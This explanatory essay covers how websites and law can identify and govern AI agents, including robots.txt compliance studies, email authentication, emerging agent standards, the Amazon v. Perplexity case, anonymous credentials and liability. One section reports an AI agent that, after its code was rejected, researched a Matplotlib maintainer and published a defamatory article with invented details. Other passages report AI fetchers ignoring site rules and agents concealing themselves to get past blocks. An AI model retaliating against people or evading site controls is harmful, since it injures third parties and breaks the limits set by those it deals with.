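Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether bots obey robots.txt in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. They put three increasingly strict versions of the file on a university website, for two weeks each. The first set a 30-second wait between pages, the second allowed most bots into only one section, and the third banned most bots completely. The table shows how far some well-known bots complied, where 1 means completely.

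| Bot | Had its owner promised to obey? | 30-second wait | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Average for all bots | – | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

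Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. That is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the effect, because many bots already left 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to. Some of the low compliance scores may also come from impostors using a well-known bot's name. Still, 15 of the 47 bots in the full-ban test never fetched robots.txt, the file that contains the rules.

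The most recent evidence concerns software that fetches pages when a user asks a question, which is closer to what a buyer's agent does. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) had several AI services read pages on websites the researchers controlled, between September and November 2026. For 99.9% of its page requests, Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour. They saw no such request from OpenAI's or xAI's fetchers. The test sites allowed every bot, so no fetcher broke a ban, but one that never reads robots.txt would comply with a ban only by chance.

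A company that obeys a voluntary rule can later decide that the rule doesn't cover it. In 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User bot obeyed the full ban in robots.txt, and Kim and colleagues listed OpenAI as having promised to respect the file. OpenAI now says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to the bot's fetches because a person starts them.

xAI's fetcher was harder still to govern. It presented itself as an ordinary browser, sent a median of six requests per question, and used addresses on more than a thousand networks, so a site could not easily have singled it out. None of the services waited when an overloaded server asked them to, through a standard message called Retry-After.

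Figures from TollBit, which sells content licensing and so has an interest in the problem, suggest that disobedience has grown. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3%. PPC Land (2026) reports TollBit's finding that about 15% of identified page-fetching agents in Europe reached off-limits pages in the first half of 2026. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show a rise from 13% to 15%.

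### Email authentication

Email originally had no check on the sender's address, so anyone could send a message that appeared to come from a bank. Engineers later added three voluntary standards.

- SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server compares the sender with the list.
- DKIM adds a signature to each message. The receiving server checks it with a public key from the domain's DNS records.
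- DMARC lets the owner say what receivers should do with a message that uses its domain but fails these checks. They can deliver it, treat it as suspicious or reject it.

Email authentication long faced a similar problem to the operator and the website in the game. Receivers couldn't reject unauthenticated mail while so many honest senders still sent it, and senders gained little from authenticating while receivers accepted mail without it. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a scan of 12 million domains, found SPF on 56.5% of them, and on only 60.2% of the million most popular domains, about two decades after engineers proposed it.

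In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began to require email authentication. Anyone who sent more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts needed SPF, DKIM and at least the mildest DMARC policy, or Google might delay or refuse their mail. Google later reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%, or 265 billion messages in 2024. This is Google's own figure, but the drop is too large to be just part of a slow trend. Microsoft introduced similar rules for Outlook.com in 2025.

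Spammers can authenticate their mail too, so the rules made senders easier to identify and block without making them honest.

### Why senders complied and crawlers didn't

The most important difference between Gmail's rules for bulk senders and robots.txt is that Gmail refuses mail from senders that don't comply, while robots.txt alone doesn't block any crawler. Few businesses can afford to lose all their customers with Gmail addresses.

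The standards also differ in whether compliance benefits the party that complies. Email authentication takes an honest sender some work, but it helps the sender's mail arrive. Obeying robots.txt means giving up pages that a crawler's operator wants, so the operator gains by ignoring the file no matter how many others obey it. The adoption game therefore describes email authentication but not robots.txt. It describes agents' signatures only if sites give better treatment to agents that identify themselves. If sites use the signatures mainly to block agents, operators will prefer not to sign.

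Some large companies have begun refusing agents. Maynard, in *Des agents silencieux sont déjà présents sur votre site*, reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent from its store on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Amazon complained that Muse hadn't identified itself and seemed to store customers' login details. On 13 October, JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customers' accounts, and Citi, Schwab and Bank of America took similar steps that week. (Maynard works for Akamai, which sells tools for managing bots.) A bank that refuses every outside agent gives none of them a reason to sign, whereas Google and Yahoo told senders exactly what they had to do to get their mail accepted.

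Websites also can't require a signature from every visitor the way Gmail can require authentication from every bulk sender. Every honest bulk sender can authenticate, but people's browsers don't sign their requests, and an unsigned agent can look like a person. Maynard gives the example of OpenAI's Dots, which signs its requests when it runs in the cloud but not when it runs on the customer's computer. OpenAI advises customers to switch to their own computer if a site blocks the cloud version.

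The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page excludes techniques for telling non-participating bots from human visitors, so sites need another way to detect those bots. The evidence on that is mixed. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how ready shops are for agents, cites research showing that agents browse in recognisably different ways from people, but also research showing that puzzles and similar challenges don't reliably stop them. If sites become able to detect agents reliably by their behaviour, they could turn away unsigned agents without turning away people, and signing would spread much faster.

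### Where agent standards stand in December 2026

A company that says it "supports" a standard may have done anything from attending a meeting to processing millions of transactions with it. The table separates these stages.

| Work | Stage | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| AUDIT, on tracing delegated authority (IETF) | Proposal | An exploratory session in November |
| Trust and identity focus group (ITU) | Proposal | Discussions whose results go to other standards bodies |
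| AI Agent Standards Initiative (NIST) | Consultation | Responses from the public and a summary of them |
| Web Bot Auth (IETF) | Draft | Competing drafts by individual engineers |
| Google's signed requests | Trial | Signatures on some requests from some agents |
| Agent Name Service | Specification | A Linux Foundation standard that operators can choose to use |
| x402 | Measured use | More than 75 million payments by December 2025, according to Srinivasan |

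x402, a payment protocol, is the only entry with a large measured volume. A successful x402 payment benefits both parties immediately, even if no other site uses the protocol, so adoption is much less of a problem for x402 than for signatures.

**Web Bot Auth** is late. The working group's charter, which the IETF approved on 23 October 2025, set deadlines of April 2026 for two specifications and August for a guide to running the system. At the first meeting, several engineers questioned whether the group had defined the problem. John Levine compared it to email spam, where reputation systems took three decades to develop, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). According to a later IETF slide, the group had no clear view of its scope.

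By September 2026, the list of milestones still had no documents attached. The group's July agenda gave 40 minutes each to two proposals with different aims (IETF, 2026). *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is meant to show which operator sent each request. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) is meant to let a site admit wanted bots and limit how much they do without tying any request to a particular sender. In December, Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* still described Web Bot Auth as under development.

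The standard's text is not yet final, but Srinivasan reports that OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard already use the underlying signature method for agents' traffic. Google signs some requests from its Google-Agent fetcher, but Search Engine Journal notes that Google tells websites to keep relying mainly on older checks, such as network addresses. This advice is sensible during a trial, since a site that refused unsigned requests would also refuse many of Google's own, but it gives sites little reason to start checking signatures.

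**AUDIT** is at an earlier stage. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposes a common way to record who started an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed as one agent passed the task to another. The IETF declined this first request for a session in July, but a session on the subject took place at its November meeting in San Francisco, which Flanagan attended. Her privacy objection to identifying agents also applies to records of delegation. Engineers use such sessions to find out whether they agree enough to form a working group, so a standard is still some way off.

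NIST, the US standards agency, hosts the centre that leads the AI Agent Standards Initiative. A panel in February set out the initiative's plans for voluntary standards on agents' security, identity and authorisation, according to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plans included meetings with people in education, healthcare and finance about what stops them from using agents. Separately, NIST's cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a concept paper about agents' identity and received about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update. This shows strong interest, but responding to a consultation does not commit anyone to adopting a standard.

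Biometric Update reports that the ITU's focus group began work on 9 July, backed by 54 governments and more than 400 participants. It held its first in-person meeting in Paris at the end of November and plans to meet again in Geneva in January 2027.

The most useful figure for ANS would be how many agents look up a name before dealing with its owner. For Web Bot Auth, it would be how many sites treat a signed request differently from an unsigned one. Counts of registered names or keys and the size of Cloudflare's directory don't measure either of these.

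### One standard or many?

Competing standards for the same job can stop any of them from succeeding. Suppose 60% of sites check signatures, well above the 25% that makes signing worthwhile in the earlier game, but they divide evenly among three incompatible formats. An operator then loses by signing, whether it adopts one format or all three. Adopting one subtracts 1 from its payoff and adds 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, while adopting all three subtracts 3 and adds 2.4.

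Engineers worry that standards will split into incompatible versions. In February, an IETF group considered a draft on keys for signed web requests that tried to serve many uses at once. A critic whom Hardt (2026) quotes predicted that people would choose incompatible variants and end up in isolated ecosystems. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs the ITU group, wants to avoid what happened with people's digital identities, which still work poorly across borders after years of effort. China has its own national standard for connecting agents, so the same division could appear between countries.

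Many of these standards do different jobs. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less direct duplication between two of the main standards bodies than one might expect. Email needed SPF, DKIM and DMARC together, because each covers something the others miss.

Both sides can be right, because one standard for each job would avoid most of the waste, and there are several jobs. The harder disputes are about what the job is. Meunier and Major's draft helps site operators who want to know whom they are dealing with, while Rescorla and Barnes's helps those who only want to avoid being overwhelmed. A single standard would have to leave one group's need unmet or offer both options, and the critic in Hardt's message would object to offering both.

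### Old protocols or new ones?

Most respondents to NIST favoured adapting existing standards, according to Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its identity programme. This is weak evidence that they are right, since many of them probably sell products built on those standards. Kühlewind's proposal is better evidence because it lists existing tools for delegating access, identifying software, attesting to what is running and tracing requests. The only entirely new piece it calls for is a common format for the records. Older protocols have also been tested for years, and people already run software that uses them.

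The argument for new rules is that the old ones were written for familiar kinds of client. Chen and colleagues point out that an AI service fetches a page for one user, as a browser does, rewrites it for a model, and may then use its stored copy to answer other people's questions. Because the service fits no single role, its developer can choose which rules apply. OpenAI's reading of robots.txt is an example, since the standard covers crawlers and doesn't mention fetches that a user starts.

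Chen and colleagues also identify two gaps in existing web mechanisms. An agent can't tell an overloaded site which requests are essential and which are exploratory. And the rules on how long a stored copy stays fresh apply to whole pages, while an AI answer may combine parts of several.

But the researchers also found that developers often ignore clear rules. OpenAI and xAI reused stored copies of pages marked "no-store", an instruction not to keep a copy. Anthropic did too at first, but in mid-October it started fetching a fresh copy each time on the researchers' own sites. It did this by changing its policy, without needing a new protocol. New wording would remove OpenAI's argument about robots.txt, but it wouldn't give OpenAI a reason to comply.

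### Voluntary adoption or legal compulsion?

Officials on the February panel argued that voluntary standards work, and cited the internet's open protocols. Austin Marin, then acting head of the centre behind the US initiative, also said brake lights are red because industry agreed on it, not because the government required it. But US federal safety rules do require red brake lights, even if manufacturers had mostly settled on the colour first. Email since 2024 is a better example, because no law made bulk senders authenticate their messages.

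The best evidence that compulsion works also comes from email. In 2017, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt SPF, DKIM and DMARC within a year. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that the share of agencies using DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months, and later to more than 99%. But a government ordering its own agencies is an unusually easy case. US phone companies are legally required to sign calls, yet most haven't fully installed the technology.

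Judie Rinearson, the payments lawyer, welcomes the industry's work on protocols but thinks long-term trust in agents will require regulation. A law could constrain the large companies that run the most popular agents, which are also the easiest to identify, but it would do much less to constrain an anonymous operator abroad.

The law can also support a standard without requiring anyone to adopt it. Srinivasan explains that under a 2021 Supreme Court decision, liability for computer fraud in the US depends on whether someone got past a technical barrier, not on whether they broke a written policy. She argues that a site that demands a valid signature would have a stronger claim against an intruder than one that only publishes a robots.txt file. Her argument is plausible but not settled. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a preliminary injunction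 that a retailer had won against a shopping agent whose developer had chosen not to announce it.

The change in email was also not entirely voluntary, since senders complied because two private companies would otherwise have refused their mail. This was faster than legislation and worked across borders, but the companies were not accountable to anyone for the rules they chose. Google had little reason to keep out mail that met its conditions, but a store with its own shopping agent may want to keep out rival agents no matter how well they identify themselves. Srinivasan wants competition authorities to watch for this. It may therefore be more useful to impose legal requirements on large receivers than on agents. A law could require any receiver that refuses unsigned agents to publish its conditions and admit agents that meet them.

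## What should happen to agents nobody vouches for?

Some agents will always arrive without a sponsor, a track record or a recognised name. Websites and other agents need a rule for dealing with them, but a rule strict enough to stop those run by thieves will usually shut out some run by honest people too.

### Who the unvouched are

| Party | Why nobody vouches for it | What it could still offer |
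|---|---|---|
| A newcomer, such as a data seller on its first day | It has no record yet | Goods that pass inspection, or a deposit |
| An individual running an agent at home | No company stands behind the agent | The owner's name, or a deposit |
| A person who withholds their name for good reason | Getting a vouch could reveal who they are | Proof of a relevant fact that leaves out the name |
| An agent whose operator has vanished | Nobody is there to apply for a vouch or renew one | Very little |
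| A deliberate cheat | A careful voucher would turn it down | Anything that costs less than it expects to steal |

People can have ordinary reasons for withholding their names. Flanagan, for instance, mentions people with disabilities whose agents help them use websites, and people whose agents help them look for affordable housing.

Operators can abandon their agents simply by losing interest. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain, writing on Lawfare, discusses agents that people "set and forget", and recalls a program that spread across the internet in 1988 against its author's intentions. Removing it was fairly easy because the internet was small and experts ran most of the machines on it. Today the internet is large, and experts no longer run most of its machines.

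A counterparty often can't tell these parties apart because all of them can arrive with a new key, a new domain name and no ratings. A cheat will also claim to be a newcomer. IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* summarises a workshop where participants agreed that people still have a very limited ability to identify who is acting online, for whom and with what intent.

Suppose 100 unvouched sellers each offer the $20 data file. They include 35 newcomers, 30 individuals, 5 people withholding their names, 10 abandoned agents and 20 cheats. If the abandoned agents send broken files, 70 of the 100 sellers will deliver. The buyer needs at least a 0.8 probability of delivery, so she should refuse them all. Buying from every seller would lose her 30 × $20 − 70 × $5 = $250, while buying only from the 70 that deliver would gain her $350.

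Vouching makes matters worse for sellers without a sponsor. If 70 of 100 sellers are good and 30 of the good ones find sponsors, only 40 of the remaining 70 are good. The probability that a seller without a sponsor is good then falls from 0.70 to 0.57. As it gets easier for most honest sellers to find a sponsor, buyers have more reason to refuse the honest sellers who can't.

### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

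Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the library's code on GitHub. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent then looked up his past contributions and personal information, and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. According to Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the article presented invented details as fact. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports his estimate that about a quarter of online commenters took the agent's side.

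The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no company could shut it down. At first nobody knew whose it was. Its operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator claimed to have sent the agent little more than five-to-ten-word replies, and denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. But the agent kept running for six days after the article appeared. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no provider could see everything the agent was doing.

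In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The agent researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could have, which supports the first explanation, but nobody can verify the operator's story. These are one victim's estimates, but they show that an anonymous confession does little to establish whether the operator was a careless hobbyist or a harasser with a plausible cover story.

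Turning the agent away kept its code out of Matplotlib, but it didn't protect Shambaugh. The agent could still publish somewhere else.

### The case for refusing them

A buyer who refuses an unknown seller gives up at most a $5 gain, while buying risks $20 or more. An honest seller also loses little from being refused if it can soon find a sponsor or put down a deposit.

Refusing also gives honest operators a reason to identify themselves, as Gmail's rules did for bulk senders.

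Srinivasan argues that if platforms can't tell agents acting in good faith from the rest, they will move more of their content behind paywalls and logins. If she is right, turning away unidentified agents may keep more of the web open to everyone else.

Perhaps the best reason is that nobody can be made to stop an unvouched agent when it goes wrong. Cloudflare's Trusted Agent Delegation proposal would require operators to act on reports of abuse, but Shambaugh had no operator to report the abuse to.

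### The case for admitting them

The privacy objection to shared identifiers is stronger than the objection to tracking people's browsing. A browsing history shows what someone did, but Flanagan points out that an agent's requests may also show its user's goals, her constraints and which decisions she was willing to delegate.

But being anonymous to websites doesn't protect a user from the company that makes her agent. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* describes a proposed class action over Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. The plaintiffs allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of each page users visited, even after they switched off access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on the claim.

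A second argument is that shutting out unknown sellers reduces competition. If a seller needs a record before it can trade, it can never start building one, so established sellers face less pressure on price and quality. Websites may also have commercial reasons, unrelated to safety, for keeping agents out, since an agent can buy something without its user seeing an advertisement.

Even Srinivasan, who wants agents to prove their identity, warns that "a new cartel" could emerge if only agents approved by a few identity providers can use the web. She therefore wants simpler registration for small developers and exemptions for the smallest.

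The strength of each case depends on what the agent wants to do. Refusal is reasonable if one bad act could empty a bank account, but hard to defend if the agent only wants to read a public page or sell a two-cent file.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon using the customer's own account. Before its release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity launched it anyway and chose not to send the line of text that would have let Amazon detect and block the agent.

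The dispute is about whether a store can refuse an agent that its customer has chosen. Finding someone responsible wasn't the main problem, because Amazon knew which company made the agent and its customers had accounts.

Amazon argues that a business can refuse agents. When it blocked Meta's Muse agent in September 2026, its spokesperson said that agents like Muse should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps, which she said have the same obligations to restaurants (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The comparison is reasonable, but a customer who uses Perplexity's Comet is also a bit like someone who brings a friend to help her shop.

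Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI shopping assistant in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. A federal judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. This was the first federal appeals court ruling on whether agents may legally access a website for their users, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

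The federal law applies to whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned for the court as follows:

- The assistant is a tool, and only a person or organisation can break this law.
- Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's directly. The browser on the user's computer did that, then sent screenshots to Perplexity and received instructions.
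- It was therefore the user who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.
- Courts should read an ambiguous criminal law narrowly, and Amazon's reading might have made its own customers accomplices to a crime.

The ruling doesn't give agents a general right to enter websites. Smith wrote that Amazon could still use its terms of service to regulate access, and that on different facts, Perplexity might control the assistant closely enough to be accessing the site itself. The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the assistant does. Because the court decided only who accessed the site, it didn't test Srinivasan's argument that a site demanding valid signatures would have a stronger case.

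Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the ruling still stood after a further decision on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. Most recently, at the start of December, a judge narrowed the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case is still undecided.

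### Anonymous credentials

A website may not need to know who owns an agent if it can keep the agent from flooding it with requests. Anonymous credentials can do this. An issuer checks that the owner qualifies, for instance by having an account with it, and signs a token that the agent can later redeem without revealing whose it is.

The issuer can sign the token without seeing it. One version of Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, does this with a "blind" signature. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long, but the method is the same with small ones. Suppose the issuer's public key consists of the numbers 55 and 3, and its private key is 27. The result of each calculation is the remainder after division by 55.

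1. The agent chooses 9 as its token. It disguises this by multiplying it by 2³, which gives 72, or a remainder of 17. It sends 17 to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks that the owner qualifies, raises 17 to the power of 27, and returns the remainder, 8.
3. The agent divides 8 by 2 to remove the disguise. The result, 4, is a valid signature on 9.
4. The agent gives 9 and 4 to a website, which computes 4³ = 64. The remainder is 9, so the signature is valid. The website records the token so that nobody can spend it twice.

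The issuer saw only 17 and 8, and the website sees only 9 and 4. Even if they share these numbers, they can't use them to work out which visit belongs to which owner. They might be able to work it out from the timing, though, if very few people are using the system.

Cloudflare has deployed Privacy Pass since 2019, and the system scales to billions of tokens a day, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes using similar methods to limit what agents do.

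A newer draft, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), lets an agent use one credential several times up to a limit. If the limit is k uses per website, the agent sends a tag computed from three things:

tag = F(secret, website, i), where i is a whole number from 1 to k.

The agent also proves, without revealing the secret or i, that the secret belongs to a signed credential and that i is within the range. The tags look unrelated, so the website can't tell that they came from one agent. But there are only k possible tags, so once the agent has used them all, it has to repeat one on its next visit, and the website rejects it. Another draft, Anonymous Credit Tokens, works more like a prepaid balance. Cloudflare Research's *ACT Demo* explains that the server can't tell which user is spending credits, but that tokens can be revoked by setting their value to zero.

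This privacy limits a website's control over agents. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their proposal for anonymous agents doesn't support lists of welcome or banned agents, or auditing of what agents do. A website can limit each agent to ten requests but can't ban an agent that misused them. The proposal doesn't authenticate websites either, so the buyer of the data file learns nothing about the seller from it.

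### Proof of personhood

A proof of personhood makes bans possible again without requiring a name. The issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before. World ID does this by scanning people's irises. The person's software keeps a secret and computes a different pseudonym for each website:

pseudonym = H(secret, website),

where H is a hash function. It also proves that the secret belongs to someone who has enrolled, without revealing which person. A website that bans the pseudonym bans the person, because she can't make another one for that site. Two websites see different pseudonyms, so they can't use them to combine their records.

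This helps individuals who run their own agents and people with good reason to withhold their names. It leaves out people who have no official documents or won't let a company scan their eyes. It also works poorly for companies, because a business's agent doesn't represent any one person. An abandoned agent can keep using its owner's credential until it expires, so short expiry dates are important.

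A cheat can enrol like anyone else, or pay to use other people's credentials. If those people charge $5, a new identity costs $5 instead of almost nothing. That will deter someone who steals $2 at a time but not someone who steals $200.

Personhood systems can also bring back the gatekeeper, because a single issuer would decide who counts as a person online. According to sysdesign-wiki's summary, Cloudflare's position is that the open web must make agents both anonymous and accountable without a single gatekeeper. But with five independent issuers, one person may be able to enrol with each and get five identities. The issuers could prevent this by comparing their records, but that would create the central database the system was meant to avoid. A small number of issuers, with several identities per person, is probably an acceptable compromise for most purchases.

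### Starting small

A buyer can also limit her losses without any credential by splitting the purchase. Suppose the $20 file comes in ten $2 parcels, each worth $2.50 to the buyer and costing the seller $1.20 to supply. She pays for one parcel at a time and stops as soon as one is missing or bad, so one act of cheating costs her $2.

This works well against sellers that have nothing to deliver. If all dishonest sellers are like this, she gains $5 in total from an honest seller and loses $2 to a dishonest one. She should start buying if

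5p − 2(1 − p) > 0,

or p > 2/7. She therefore needs a probability of only about 0.29, instead of the 0.8 she needs to buy the whole file at once.

A seller that does have the file can wait for a better moment to cheat. It earns 80 cents on each parcel it delivers, or $2 if it takes a payment and delivers nothing. With n parcels left, it earns $0.80n by being honest to the end, which is more than $2 only if n is above 2.5. Carrying on honestly therefore pays more than cheating only while at least three parcels remain. (At $1.50 per parcel, in line with the $15 that the file cost the seller in the earlier example, it takes at least five.)

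The seller does even better by delivering nine parcels and cheating on the tenth. A buyer who expects this won't pay for the tenth, so the ninth becomes the last paid parcel. The seller then has no reason to deliver the ninth, so the buyer won't pay for that either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, rules out the eighth parcel and every one before it. If both sides know there are exactly ten parcels and that the seller cares only about money, they never trade.

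One solution is to leave the number of parcels open. Suppose that after each parcel, the buyer wants another with probability w. A seller that is always honest then expects to earn 0.8/(1 − w) dollars, which is at least $2 if w is 0.6 or more. A buyer who needs new data every week could easily meet this condition.

Trade can also survive a known last parcel if the buyer thinks the seller might be honest on principle. Let p be her probability that it would never cheat, and assume that otherwise it cares only about money. She needs p to be at least 0.8 to pay for the last parcel. If p is lower than this with two parcels left, a selfish seller can deliver the first of them sometimes, to make itself look honest and get paid for the second. If it always delivered, though, delivery would tell her nothing and she wouldn't pay for the last parcel. In equilibrium it delivers just often enough for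 a delivery to raise her estimate to 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of delivery is then p/0.8. She needs this chance to be at least 0.8 too, so she should buy if p is at least 0.8² = 0.64. Each additional parcel multiplies the threshold by 0.8 again, and for ten parcels it is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

This assumes that both sides reason very carefully, which GPT-5.1 didn't do in Erlei and Meub's markets. It also requires each parcel to be useful on its own and easy to check. If the file is worthless until it is complete, a seller that withholds the last parcel can cost the buyer all $20.

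Small first purchases limit each buyer's loss, but someone who steals one $2 payment with each of 10,000 identities still makes $20,000. A marketplace that also required proof of personhood could hold each person to one identity, so the two measures work better together.

### When there is nobody to sue

None of this would have helped Shambaugh. He wasn't buying anything, so he had no payment to put in escrow or split into parcels. The Legal Context Protocol records the terms that two parties accept, but he never accepted any. Even if he had won a lawsuit, he wouldn't have known who to collect from. Victims like him need rules that apply to people who never agreed to deal with each other.

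**Holding the operator liable** makes the most sense in principle, because the operator chose to run the agent, gave it instructions and could have stopped it. Since January 2026, California has barred people who develop, modify or use an AI system from defending themselves in court by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A victim would still have to prove the rest of the case, and it isn't clear how a court would treat an operator who hadn't read their agent's defamatory article before it appeared.

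The victim also has to find the operator. US courts allow lawsuits against unnamed defendants, and the victim can then ask the court to order a website to hand over its account records. But this is expensive, and the records may contain only a false name. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim et al., 2026) concludes that there is still no reliable way to trace a harmful agent to the account that deployed it. It also notes that many such agents use vendor-hosted models, even when the operator is a sophisticated attacker. The vendor should therefore have an account to investigate. Operators can make tracing harder by using several vendors, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, or avoid vendors altogether by running an open model at home.

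**Registration** would make operators easier to find. Each agent could have a number linked to a responsible person, whose name the registry would reveal only under a court order. The closest requirement in EU law is in the AI Act, which makes companies register high-risk AI systems, but it covers products rather than each running copy, and an ordinary shopping agent isn't high-risk. US drone owners also have to register and mark their number on the drone, where an inspector can read it, but an agent can leave its number out. A register would therefore work only if websites refused unregistered agents, which would exclude some of the same people as other forms of refusal.

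**Liability for the developer** has the advantage that developers are usually easy to find and often have money. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they weren't careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it wouldn't compensate Shambaugh for harm to his reputation or the buyer for her $20. It also exempts free, open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. The European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

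madewithlove's *Bots and Boundaries* argues that blaming the maker of OpenClaw is like blaming a carmaker for a hit-and-run. That is mostly right, although carmakers do pay if the brakes fail. An agent that can rewrite its own personality file and publish articles without anyone's approval arguably has bad brakes. Still, making volunteers liable for everything people do with free software could end much of it, including software that has nothing to do with agents.

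**Making platforms liable** could help even if nobody finds the operator, because the platform can remove an article or suspend an account. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what others post. In the EU, a hosting company can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act promptly. The EU rule seems better suited to agents because it gives platforms a reason to act on complaints without requiring them to vet every agent in advance, which would lead them to refuse unknown ones. It could also lead platforms to remove lawful criticism to be safe, so the agent's owner needs a way to appeal without making their name public.

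**Compulsory insurance** deals with operators who can be found but can't pay. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed it for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the proposal did not become law. If one agent in 10,000 caused $50,000 of harm each year, cover would cost about $5 per agent per year before the insurer's expenses. Nobody has the data to say whether those numbers are realistic. An operator who hides from victims will probably not buy insurance.

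In the UK, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of untraced drivers with money from a levy on insurers, which is funded by honest drivers' premiums. A similar fund for victims of untraced agents could collect a small fee from companies that sell access to AI models, since most operators pay one of them. The EU's product liability rules already allow member states to set up compensation schemes for cases where no liable company exists. A fund would need independent evidence that an agent caused the harm, because an operator could have their own agent attack a friend and share the payment. It would also have to decide how much to pay for a damaged reputation, which is harder to value than a physical injury.
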